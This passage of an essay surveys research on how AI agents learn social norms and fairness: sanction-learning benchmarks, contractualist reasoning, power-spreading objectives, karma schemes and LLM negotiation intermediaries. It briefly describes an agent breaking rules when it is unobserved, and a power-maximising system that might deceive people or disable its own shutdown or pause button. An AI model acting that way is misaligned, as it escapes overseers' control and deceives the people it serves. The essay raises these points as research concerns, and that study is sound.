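Vinitsky and colleagues note that real norms can discriminate unfairly against classes of people, and a classifier trained on sanctions would learn those norms as readily as fair ones. If impatient drivers honk at cars that stop for people waiting at a crossing, a car that learned from honking would stop less often. An agent should therefore use what it learns from sanctions to forecast what others will do, and add it to its standard for what they ought to do only after someone has checked it against the law and the interests of the people it affects.

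### Normative competence and its institutions

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors argue that AI agents need *normative competence*, which is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust. They distinguish this from *normative compliance*, which is following a community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. An agent that had competence without compliance could recognise when it was unobserved and break the rules then.

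Current language models are still weak at learning unfamiliar rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cafés and shops with one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as queueing in a zigzag. A red X appeared over anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps, the model had to complete new tasks in the same place and in an unfamiliar one. The best model finished its tasks without breaking the rule in only 55.3 percent of the tests.

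Models could sometimes learn from sanctions against themselves, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned. Further training hardly improved this. A robotaxi with the same weakness would have to break each new city's customs and annoy people to learn them.

Models also copy habits that nobody enforces. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer had to discover a hidden rule about how to write its messages, or the other agents wouldn't share their answers to exam questions. Remembering past conversations wasn't enough, even with a leading model. Adding a component for inferring norms helped, but when the other agents also had harmless quirks, such as using the made-up word "velmish", the newcomer treated the quirks as part of the rule. It kept copying them even when it was explicitly penalised for doing so.

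Hadfield and her co-authors propose *Model Specification Institutions*, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for AI agents and decide unclear cases, so that agents wouldn't have to work everything out alone. For example, a local politician might ask an agent choosing suppliers for a shop to drop a firm that had opposed the politician's re-election. If the shop had joined such an institution, the agent could look up the relevant standard or send the question to a jury.

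Several bodies may claim the right to tell an agent what to do. *Normative Modules* (2024) offers one way to test those claims. Its agents criticised one another for breaking the community's rules, and an agent learned to disregard an institution whose rulings had no authority in the group. This test can show an agent whose rules people enforce, but not whose rules deserve to be followed. For a car, the law is a reasonable starting point, with local custom filling in what the law leaves open.

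The most contentious part of the proposal is that agents should help punish violations, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that flouts court orders. The argument is that people already do this, and if AI agents replaced them and traded with anyone, firms would have less reason to obey the law.

But mistakes would be common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suppliers are cheats, and an agent correctly classifies 95 percent of each group. It would refuse to deal with 19 cheats and 49 honest suppliers, so about 72 percent of the suppliers it punished would be innocent. If thousands of shops used the same agent, an innocent supplier might lose nearly all its customers at once. Agents should therefore act on something like a court judgment instead of their own suspicions, and suppliers should be able to appeal. Direct penalties against people, such as blocking their car, need stronger safeguards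 than a refusal to trade.

### Choosing terms that everyone could accept

A standard can tell an agent that the SUV driver broke a rule, but a concession policy also needs a target, such as taking turns. *Contractualism* sets the target by asking what the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, point out that working this out takes time and computing power, so an agent should often use a shortcut. It chooses a method m, such as following a familiar rule or simulating a negotiation, to

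maximise E[product of everyone's gains − cost of using m]

The gains from cooperation are measured against what each party would get without it. In an ordinary case, following the rule takes little effort and gives the right answer. In an unusual or high-stakes case, it may be worth simulating what everyone would say. For example, enforcing a 10 pm noise limit on New Year's Eve helps nobody if every neighbour has been invited to the party and agreed to the noise.

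Researchers tested four ways of prompting models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. In half the cases, the agent had to break a rule to benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these cases and well on the rest. Those told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most text. Those told to choose between the two methods were less accurate than the negotiating models, though still highly accurate, and wrote less text. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, so the test shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning but doesn't show whether the reasoning is right.

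The choice of starting point matters as much as the method. Compared with having no settled order at the bridge, taking turns gains each driver about 2.3 a round, while always letting the SUV go first leaves the hatchback driver worse off, so that driver would refuse. If the starting point is instead the present habit, in which the SUV always goes first, taking turns would lose the SUV driver 3.5 a round, so that driver would refuse. The agent would then recommend keeping the habit. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which counts against starting from a habit that rests on the threat of a crash, but the formula alone can't identify coercion.

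### Protecting people with few options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that spreads power more evenly without estimating what anyone wants or would agree to. They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could reach, and how reliably. For each person, the system squares the chance of reaching each possible goal and adds up the results to get a number, X. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 1, because squaring the chances gives unreliable outcomes less weight.

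Leaving aside a further adjustment for changes over time, the system then tries to maximise

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)

Suppose one person has ten reliable options and another has two, for a score of −0.6. Giving the first person another option raises the score by about 0.009, while giving it to the second raises it by 0.167, about 18 times as much. The formula also discourages taking away a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the score is −1. Taking away one person's choice leaves that person with an X of 1, which alone contributes −1, so the total stays below −1 however many options the other person gains.

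In a small simulation, a robot and a person shared a grid with a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot would share power fairly.

Heitzig and Potham list several worrying side effects. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that raised their total power, and it might disable a button for destroying it, or even one for pausing it. It also doesn't take fault into account. It counts the SUV driver's ability to barge as an option like any other, and counts against it only the options that barging removes from other people.

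### Paying for priority with karma

*Karma schemes* keep a record of who has given way. In a 2019 paper on "karma games", Censi, Bolognani and colleagues proposed giving each driver points that money can't buy. At a junction, drivers bid points, and whoever goes first passes points to whoever waits. The researchers calculated how self-interested drivers would bid and found that the results came close to what a central planner could achieve.

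Suppose the drivers of the SUV and the hatchback start with 10 karma points each, and whoever goes first gives the other 2 points. An SUV driver who insists on going first runs out after five crossings and then has to wait, while the hatchback driver has 20 points to use when in a hurry. GamePlan had no such transfer, so a driver could gain priority by looking aggressive without weakening their claim to later turns.

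However, an SUV driver with no points left can still barge in, and the hatchback will still have to brake. The scheme needs a trustworthy record and some penalty for ignoring it, which makes it easier to use among robotaxis than among human drivers. It also needs exceptions for ambulances and for people without accounts, such as pedestrians.

### A neutral go-between

Negotiators often miss deals that would benefit both sides, because each is afraid to reveal what it wants. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a language model as a confidential go-between. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, after a pair agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it until the price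 is fixed, but can then reveal it safely.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants who had the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it, and rated the deal as fairer. Some of the difference may come from the attention participants received in the interview, which the control group didn't have. The study also didn't check whether the new terms worked in practice.

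The go-between hardly changed the balance of power between buyer and seller. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms about payment, timing and the transfer of the domain. Either side could keep the original deal by saying no, so a seller who had settled for too little couldn't get more unless the buyer volunteered it. A neutral intermediary can increase the total value that two parties divide, but it can correct an unfair split only if it is given a standard of fairness and the authority to apply it.

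### When two fair agents disagree

Agents that each have a standard of fairness may still fail to reach a deal if their standards differ. Levine and colleagues mention two formal versions of the ideal agreement, which match the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the earlier example with a cap on the second party's share, the Nash solution split 100 into 70 and 30, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution split it into 76 and 24. Suppose the first party's agent uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and asks for 76, while the second party's agent uses the Nash solution and asks for 30. The demands add up to 106, so if neither agent gives way, the first party falls back on its 40 and the second gets nothing, although each agent asked only for what it considered fair.

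Stastny and colleagues described this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They found that learning algorithms designed to cooperate can fail to do so when there are several reasonable ways to share the gains. They proposed an agent that can act on more than one idea of fairness, so it can accept the other side's when necessary. In this example, the agents could toss a coin to choose between the two splits, which would give them 73 and 27 on average.

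If an agent accepts any sincere idea of fairness, others can exploit it by inventing a convenient one. The agent could limit the damage by accepting only rules that the other side would also follow if their positions were reversed. But a firm that is usually the stronger party could still serve its own interests by picking a rule that favours stronger parties and applying it consistently.

### Whose side is the agent on?

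Many people will want an agent because it can get them more than their fair share. Levine and colleagues suggest that agents should be *reasonably steerable*, which means serving their users' preferences without severely harming other people or preventing others' agents from achieving their goals. An agent could stay within this fairly loose limit and still drive a very hard bargain.

Developers have begun to write rules about whose instructions an agent should follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should treat that side's instructions as information, not orders. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives no authority by default to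 instructions that a model finds in quoted text or the output of its tools. An agent that followed these rules wouldn't obey a stranger who claimed to be a senior director.

Under such rules, a seller's agent with a real offer of 40 from another buyer could mention it and ask for 70, but it couldn't invent an offer of 60. Honesty and consideration don't determine whether it should ask for 70 or 76. That choice probably belongs to the seller, who may also accept less for the sake of a long relationship. But there are limits to what a seller or any other user can authorize. A passenger who is late for a flight can ask a robotaxi to take the fastest legal route, but can't permit it to frighten a cyclist out of the way, because the passenger has no right to trade away the cyclist's safety.
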